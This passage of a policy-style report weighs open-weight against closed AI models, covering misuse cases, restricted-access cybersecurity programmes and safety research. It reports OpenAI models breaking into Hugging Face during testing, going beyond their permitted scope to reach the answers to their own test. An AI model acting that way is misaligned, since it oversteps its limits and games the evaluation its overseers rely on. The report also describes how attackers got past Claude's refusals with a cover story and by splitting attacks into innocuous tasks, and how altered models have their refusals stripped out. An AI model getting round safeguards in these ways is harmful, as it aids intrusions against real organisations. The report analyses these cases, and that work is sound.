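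Answering guests' questions and summarising calls require no skill in virology or hacking. A rule that restricted only models with dangerous capabilities could therefore preserve Airbnb's savings, as long as adequate weaker models stayed open. Such a rule would be more likely to affect Cursor, because a model that is very good at writing code tends to be good at finding flaws in it.

### Local control, small languages and choice of supplier

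Companies that run a model on machines they control can keep customers' records from the company that made it. Developers told Mozilla that privacy and cost were their two main reasons for choosing a model. This is evidence of demand for privacy, but no one appears to have compared how often data leaks at companies that run open models and at those that use closed services. Airbnb's models also run on a service provider's machines, so Airbnb still has to trust that provider.

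There is less evidence on small languages. A convincing measurement would compare an open model adapted to a neglected language with the best closed model in that language, and count the adapted model's users. Download figures provide neither the comparison nor the count. Constantin reports that the Indian company Sarvam, which had backing to build a national model, faced a backlash for reselling DeepSeek's. An open model can evidently spare a country the cost of developing its own, but some Indians wanted a home-grown model for reasons other than cost.

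The best figures on changing suppliers come from DoorDash, which told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A company using open weights still has to do this work when it switches, but it can choose when, because the developer can't withdraw a copy the company already has. Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, so Anysphere has a ready alternative.

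The House committees see a different kind of dependence, citing new licences that require some large customers to negotiate separate agreements and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither has to affect the copies that companies already hold. But those copies would fall behind within months, and a business that needs the next version would again depend on the developer.

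### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research requires altering a model or examining its internal numbers, which customers of a closed service usually can't do. Three findings from earlier sections required different levels of access.

The discovery that refusal training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer required the least access to the model. Researchers can test this by writing the opening of a compliant answer and seeing whether the model continues it. They can also compare the probabilities the model gives to each word before and after refusal training. A closed developer could allow both tests through a controlled service if it also gave researchers the version of the model from before refusal training. Researchers could probably have made the discovery through this kind of structured access, but the developer would have had to anticipate that someone would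 want these functions.

*TamperBench* tested about 7,500 altered models and found that alteration could defeat the refusals of every original model tested. The study relied on open weights, because hosted fine-tuning would have limited it to the developer's own methods, and most companies forbid customers to train a model for harm. A developer could make an exception for a trusted laboratory, but it would then be choosing who may test its safeguards and how. This benefit of open release is partly circular, because the weaknesses that *TamperBench* measured matter most when the public has the weights.

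*Deep Ignorance* required control of the training data from the beginning, so access to someone else's finished model, open or closed, would not have helped. The researchers relied on shared data, training code and a great deal of compute. Anthropic ran its own filtering experiment, which shows that closed developers can do such research too, but outsiders then depend on the company to choose the question and publish the answer.

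These examples show that open weights make research possible, but they can't show how much would be lost without open weights. Greenblatt expected the loss to shrink substantially if companies gave outside safety researchers better access, but no company has given them enough access to test his prediction.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the models uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of the site's servers. From there they collected passwords and other credentials, and used ordinary configuration mistakes to reach the main database, which held the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking.

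After Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, its security team had to work out what the attackers had done. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code to an AI model. The team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later report by the company quoted in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the safeguards on these services could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, because both would send the same material.

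The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own hardware. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant the team did not have to send sensitive logs to another company during the break-in.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest documented case of an open model helping defenders when closed ones would not. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes the irony that a Chinese model helped an American company recover from an attack by American models. However, Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and the time saved is its own estimate. That estimate compares GLM-5.2 with slower conventional work, not with a closed model whose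 filters were off.

A closed developer could have offered such a model to a verified security team. A week-long check would have been too slow to help in July, but an account approved before the attack might have worked as well as GLM-5.2 or better. The breach therefore shows that the ordinary filters of the time failed a legitimate defender, but not that every form of restricted access would have failed.

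Hugging Face found it very useful that the model would handle malicious code, but criminals can use the same behavior. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks. One successful investigation can't show whether such a model helps defenders more often than attackers, and neither group publishes a full record of its work.

GLM-5.2 was good enough for the team to analyse the logs of an attack by stronger models, even though it was far behind Mythos Preview on CAISI's test of exploiting flaws in Chrome. If that holds for other investigations, developers could restrict the models that are best at writing exploits and still leave defenders an open model for analysing attacks. Defenders with only the weaker model would still be at a disadvantage in finding unknown flaws before attackers do, which is a harder task.

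## Recorded misuse of open and closed models

Public knowledge of malicious use comes from AI companies that monitor their own customers, security researchers who examine attacks, and charities that search for illegal images. Each group finds some kinds of misuse more easily than others. The best evidence of misuse of open models concerns sexual images, while most of the detailed cases of hacking and suspicious use in biology involve closed models.

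### Sexual images

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) documents AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The foundation is a British charity that works to get such images off the internet, and its analysts may legally view them. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse. They also counted 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. They put 65% of these videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

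The charity calls open models the tool of choice for people who make these images. Offenders can run the models on their own computers and train them further on existing images of abuse. Analysts have seen offenders on the dark web warn one another against online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the operator's records could identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use these services.

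Offenders also share small add-on files that change what an image generator produces. Training one takes little skill and only an ordinary home computer. In December 2025, analysts found 202 of these add-ons on one dark-web forum. Some reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims, child actors and other real children. People whose abuse ended years ago can therefore appear in new images.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of models that imitate particular people, analysed the published descriptions of thousands of downloadable models on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. According to the researchers' press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, one platform had nearly 35,000 such models. ASIS International's *Researchers* reports that people had downloaded them almost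 15 million times since 2022 and that 96% targeted identifiable women. Using such a model also requires the image generator it modifies, so the trade depends largely on open weights.

This is the strongest evidence of actual harm from open release. Analysts find the images and models themselves, so the evidence doesn't depend on any developer's records. But it doesn't establish what share of the images come from open models. The dark-web forums attract people who care a great deal about anonymity, while users of ordinary apps have less reason to discuss techniques there. The foundation's analysts have also found abuse images on chatbot services on the open web.

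The trend depends on what people count. The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 2025 total 14% higher than the year before. Its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports that contained such material, which rose from 193 to 491. If the totals for both years cover the same kind of material, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600 while the number of videos multiplied. Offenders may have moved to video, or analysts may have concentrated on it.

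Children are also reporting more sexual images that they believe are fakes of themselves. A British service for under-18s received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may come from ordinary editing software, and a child who finds one usually can't tell which program produced it.

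### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of AI-assisted hacking involved a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

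The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually, and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

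Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group also relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can download. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can save attackers a lot of work, but weaker evidence that it lets them do something new.

The group needed only a cover story to get round Claude's refusals, but its sustained activity eventually exposed it, and Anthropic closed its accounts. With an open model, the group would not have faced refusals or been detected and cut off in this way, but the open models of the time were months behind in hacking.

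### Later hacking cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company closed between December 2025 and August 2026. They belonged to spies, criminals and political activists, who used Claude to find targets, write malicious software, break into networks and sort what they stole. Anthropic says none of the attacks depended on a technique entirely new to defenders, but one person could do more work than before. One French-speaking activist tried to break into 42 political parties, media companies and other organisations, and got into at least 14.

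Google reports on misuse of its own Gemini models and on break-ins that its security staff investigate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, reported that attackers had begun using malicious software that calls an AI model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the following May, describes one example, PromptSpy, which sends Gemini a description of an infected phone's screen and uses the response to choose where to tap. Google could intervene because PromptSpy needed a connection to Gemini, which a program carrying its own small model would not need.

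| Operation | Model | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state espionage | Claude (closed) | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Claude (closed) | More than 20 targets, with email stolen from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group including two students | Claude (closed) | About 50 targets, with student and citizen records stolen |
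| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Claude (closed), partly through stolen access | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Claude (closed), through stolen access | At least 14 break-ins among 42 targets |
| PromptSpy | Gemini (closed) | Google disabled the assets linked to it |
| Criminals' attack on a login check | Unidentified, probably not Gemini | Google may have prevented its use |

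In the last case, criminals had found a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computers. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped the criminals, because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These clues do not show which model they used, and it could have been another company's closed service or an open model on their own machine.

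Neither Anthropic nor Google says what share of criminals use open-weight models, and the share can't be calculated from their cases. Anthropic's investigations start with misuse of Claude, a closed model, and it selected the most notable cases for publication rather than typical ones. Google's investigations of break-ins can show what the attackers did without showing which model they used.

A single operation may also use several models. Anthropic found a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps and misled customers about whom they were talking to. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote messages for more than 4,700 fake personas in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. A small model from another developer suggested replies for the company's paid human workers, and a third model produced pictures. Counting the fraud as misuse of only one model would be misleading.

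### Stolen accounts and resellers

A closed developer can monitor an account without knowing who is using it. The French-speaking activist worked for a month through other customers' API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone using a stolen key doesn't pay for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name. Google has also found criminals using automated registration to obtain premium accounts anonymously.

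Demand for stolen access has created a market. Underground services such as Xanthorox sell supposedly unrestricted models that depend on commercial ones. One group offered cheap access to Claude, but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic says every attempt to reach that model failed.

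Anthropic found no hacking through Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stricter safeguards. That is encouraging for restricted access, but Fable was available for only the last few months of the period, and few people could use Mythos. The attackers used the older or smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were evidently good enough for their purposes.

Misuse of a closed model may also improve an open one. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, as Z.ai is known in China, collected more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude over 17 days in June and July 2026. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to obtain hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu then allegedly turned to another American company's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic's account does not establish how much of GLM-5.3's ability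 came from these exchanges.

### Biological research on banned accounts

Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. It said it knew of no other company that had published such evidence. It banned the accounts but did not accuse the scientists of intending harm, and it did not name their institutions or countries.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military research institute make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned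 the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

In the second case, a researcher planning to study how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

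In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It proposed research on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. Most of this work got through because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons.

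These cases are good evidence that scientists at state institutions will evade restrictions to use American models, but they are not evidence that AI has helped anyone make a weapon. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The people involved were trained researchers, some with access to specialised laboratories, so the trials with novices are a poor guide to how much Claude helped them.

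An open model would be an obvious alternative for a scientist whose request a filter has refused, but nobody has shown how often scientists make this switch. Claude had written much of the chikungunya platform's code, which is probably why Anthropic learned how the platform redirected requests. If the developer had written the code with a model running on a private computer, Anthropic might have seen only that some requests stopped coming.

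### Military and state use

Governments have their own reason to want open weights, since no foreign company can switch off the model or read their queries. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not withdraw the weights. The researchers' paper about the tool is evidence of an experiment rather than of use in the field.

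More recent cases combine closed and local models. Anthropic banned a researcher whom it linked to institutions including the same academy. The researcher had used Claude to write software for deciding which enemy radars and missile sites to jam or attack first, and at one point set 12 places in Taiwan as the default targets. The software also connected to a model on an internal network, but Anthropic does not name that model.

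In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and produce a file on any telephone number without a court order. The finished system runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account ended Claude's help with programming but left the system in operation.

A group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Each drone was meant to carry a small language model that could choose targets, including people, and order an explosion without human approval. Anthropic reports that the group tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but does not report any use in combat.

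The unnamed local models could be open-weight releases or models that the users trained themselves. The Malian system's local model is more likely to be an open-weight release, because few consultants could train a capable language model from scratch. In both the Malian case and the drone project, the users relied on a strong closed model for difficult programming and planned to run the finished system on a local one. Restricting open models might have made the finished systems harder to run, but the programming help came from a model that was already closed.

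### Models with their refusals removed

Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The word describes models altered to stop refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release.

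These numbers show that anyone who wants a model without refusals can easily find one, but they do not measure how many dangerous models exist. A search can return the same altered model several times, because people upload it in different sizes and formats, and it can miss altered models whose names do not include the search term. Many of the original models are also too weak to help with a serious attack.

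Download counts are not much better as a measure of harm. One person may download a model repeatedly, and automated systems may fetch a new copy each time they start. Another person may download it once, share it privately with a hundred people and use it for years. The 15 million downloads of deepfake models average about 430 per model, but each downloader might have made no images or thousands.

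Downloads are also much stronger evidence of abuse when a model has few innocent uses, as with a file trained to imitate a particular woman and advertised for sexual images. A language model without refusals has many innocent uses, including writing fiction, safety research and analysing malicious code, which closed models refused to do for Hugging Face after its July breach.

### Why case counts cannot rank open and closed models

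Developers of closed models can read at least some of their customers' requests, and several publish the misuse they find. Nobody routinely monitors how people use open models on their own computers. A count of published cases would make closed models look worse, partly because their developers check for misuse.

An invented example shows how large the error could be.

| | Closed models | Open models |
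|---|---|---|
| People misusing them | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of cases that someone detects and publishes | 10% | 1% |
| Published cases | 100 | 50 |

In this example, five times as many people misuse open models as closed ones, but the public knows of twice as many cases on closed models. If only 500 people were misusing open models, the public would know of five cases. Nobody knows the actual detection rates, so the published numbers can't be used to compare misuse of open and closed models.

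Some kinds of misuse are also more likely to be recorded than others. People who make sexual images often share them, so analysts can find the images without access to the maker's computer. A computer break-in can leave traces on the victim's network, though these may not identify the model used. Someone planning a biological attack with a local model might leave no visible sign until they buy materials or release the organism. The lack of published cases of biological misuse involving open models is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

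Monitoring of closed models also has gaps. The chikungunya platform sent requests through a service that kept no record of their content. The number of bans is a poor measure of danger, because Anthropic can ban people for using Claude from a country where it is not on sale. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and later restored about 1,700 on appeal.

Users are sometimes wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. One customer, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. An investigator who asked that customer which model it used would have recorded Kimi, an open-weight model, instead of Claude.

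Police could compare misuse of open and closed models more fairly by starting with crimes instead of accounts. When they seize a suspect's computer, they could record any downloaded models and use of online AI services. If they did this for every fraud or hacking case in a given year, they could estimate how often the offenders they caught used each type of model.

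## Restricted access in practice since 2019

Most attackers in the published misuse cases used models that anyone could buy. Developers have offered some stronger models only to people they had chosen or vetted, hoping to limit misuse or give defenders a head start.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI trained four sizes of GPT-2 and in February 2019 published only the smallest, fearing that people would use the larger ones to produce misleading news and spam in bulk. It published the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. A few research groups got the larger versions early and studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, but the lack of any known disaster after the full release suggests that there had been little to prevent.

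Meta tried a different method in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply, and Meta sent the weights to those it approved, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then anyone could get the weights. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general download.

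The restricted programmes of 2026 don't hand out the weights, which stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access at launch to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source ones. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

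The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements first, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

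When places are few, it makes sense to choose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do, because one repair to a popular program protects everyone who installs it. A small hospital gains less from this approach, since it gets a safer operating system but still has nobody checking its own network.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the same class of model. When a user asks for certain high-risk help with hacking or biology, Fable 5 passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got an upgrade called Mythos 5. Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledges in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the filters would also block some legitimate security work.

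### Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that people could apply to join. By April it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals who passed an automated identity check had fewer requests blocked on OpenAI's ordinary models. Those who gave further proof that they worked in security could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less. It could, for example, examine a compiled program for flaws without the source code.

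OpenAI contrasted this with picking partners. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company later opened the programme to vetted federal, state and local government bodies. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that help should not go only to the "Fortune 50" or to companies that can afford it (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*).

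OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a published flaw in React, software that many websites use. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused a request for code to exploit the flaw, but the same model wrote and tested the code for a verified defender. It refused when the verified defender then asked it to run the attack against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, prepared that attack and tried it on a practice server.

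An identity check shows who an applicant is but not what they intend, and the GTG-1002 hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms. OpenAI also still decides what proof is good enough for access to its most permissive models. Its programme admitted far more people than Glasswing, under more predictable rules, but in both programmes a company chose whom to trust.

### The government restrictions of June 2026

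A few days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans, probably because online services don't normally check their users' nationality.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month on voluntary vetting before release, but officials were still working out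 how it would operate.

Officials had worried about AI-assisted hacking since Anthropic warned about Mythos in April. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said almost nobody in his field thought the action against Fable had "any factual basis". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" without any law or process. OpenAI went along with the request but said such approval should not become the long-term default.

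Nationality is also a poor test of who is dangerous. The order did not target American criminals. Glasswing had just admitted organisations in more than 15 countries, and a foreign power company needs to find flaws in its systems as much as an American one does.

Both restrictions were short. Hugging Face was able to try Fable while investigating its July break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol was broadly available by August.

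### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched a wider security programme called Daybreak in May and split it into two levels on 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen hacking requests, so that they can review code, analyse malicious software and investigate break-ins. Sol is still trained to refuse some requests, so OpenAI also offers GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red. OpenAI trained this model further to refuse less and to write exploits better.

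OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the results of an internal test made up of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login check.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

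The test left out the routine work Blue is for, so the table is weak evidence that Blue is almost worthless. The test also measured whether the model did what it was asked, which is a poor measure of how good the answers were. In *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, TechRadar says it could not verify the figures.

On several tests of ability, the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was no better than Sol. It wrote weaker reports on the flaws it found, and Sol did best on the standard version of ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome. Red customers therefore gain largely permission to make riskier requests. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a tool that bypasses the password store on Apple computers and decrypts a browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber provides the tool, which would also be useful to a thief, so the main protection against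 misuse is the check on the customer.

OpenAI uses identity checks, monitoring and signed statements from users, and since September it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts.

*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) notes that OpenAI had delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, days earlier because of the hacking ability it showed in testing. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) calls an Astra model. Only selected Daybreak Red customers can use GPT-6 Cyber so far, though OpenAI says it is expanding access.

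The two levels differ sharply. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of breaking into computers remotely, while Astra refused all of them even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking ability, one level higher than it rates GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Checking customers doesn't protect against a model that attacks something its user never asked it to attack, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited a service outside the permitted scope in about 5.5% of tests, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model may behave differently in a customer's network.

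### Anthropic opens its programme to applicants

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security workers use weaker models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that security teams can now apply for. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each, under the public safeguards and those for the first two levels. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results and the conditions for entry.

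| Access | Who can get it | What it allows | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Reviewing code, patching, finding flaws in one's own code | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | 34 of 50 |
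| Specialized | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests on power grids, telephone networks and flight systems | See below |

Opus 5.5 succeeds 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, which corresponds to the Specialized level, and about as often at the Red Team level. Red Team customers still can't deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems, but the filters hardly restrict them otherwise. At that level, Anthropic relies on vetting, which can take a few weeks, and on monitoring what customers do.

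The test shows that the filters separate the levels as intended, but not how often they block honest work at the Defense level or how easily a liar could get into the Red Team level.

By the autumn the two companies' programmes had become very similar. Anthropic had moved from invitations to applications, and OpenAI was giving its strongest hacking model only to selected customers.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

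A head start is useful only if defenders repair their software in time. In a 22 May update on Glasswing's first weeks, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them.

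Finding flaws turned out to be much faster than fixing them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the May totals for open-source flaws of every severity, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives the October total for patches.

| Flaws | Number | Patches | Patches as a share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
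| All open-source flaws reported by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Verified flaws found by partners and Anthropic, October totals | about 134,500 | over 9,300 | about 7% |

The May figures were early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The October figures are rough because 129,000 of the flaws come from a survey of some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

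The security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the May update by complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also disputed that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since they would help attackers, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the totals.

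A flaw that a partner found in May and left open gave attackers an opportunity once GLM-5.3 could write exploits in August. The best measure of Glasswing's benefit would therefore be the number of serious flaws removed from users' computers by the end of August. The published totals include discoveries and patches but not how many times users installed those patches.

OpenAI's programme has also led to repairs. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. It also cites a report that the owners had patched all the flaws, but ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches while other fixes were still in progress.

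### Who was left out

All of Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had their headquarters in the United States, according to the Australian IDM report *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*. The June expansion reached other countries, but ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the new partners or their locations. Foreign organisations seeking the Specialized level now also depend on a review involving the American government.

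Small defenders had to wait longer than large ones. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, when it was admitting about 200. The October access levels let in small firms and individual researchers, but individuals still can't get Red Team access. Some researchers complain that OpenAI's limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models that don't refuse requests.

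Choosing who gets access also affects competition. Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so a rival without Mythos had to compete against companies that could use it. Customers with access give up some privacy, because Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Firms that handle other people's secrets may find that hard to accept.

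Anthropic has tried to reach more people by sharing Mythos 5's results without giving direct access to the model. Since August, customers of its Claude Security service have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest repairs, but they can't give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access and announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. An attacker might still submit someone else's open-source program as his own, and a description of a flaw would help him, but he would have to use a weaker model to develop an exploit.

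By November the successor, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, was still open only to vetted organisations and, under a separate programme, vetted life scientists. Its advertised price was $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview, so approval was becoming a bigger obstacle than cost.

### Unauthorised access

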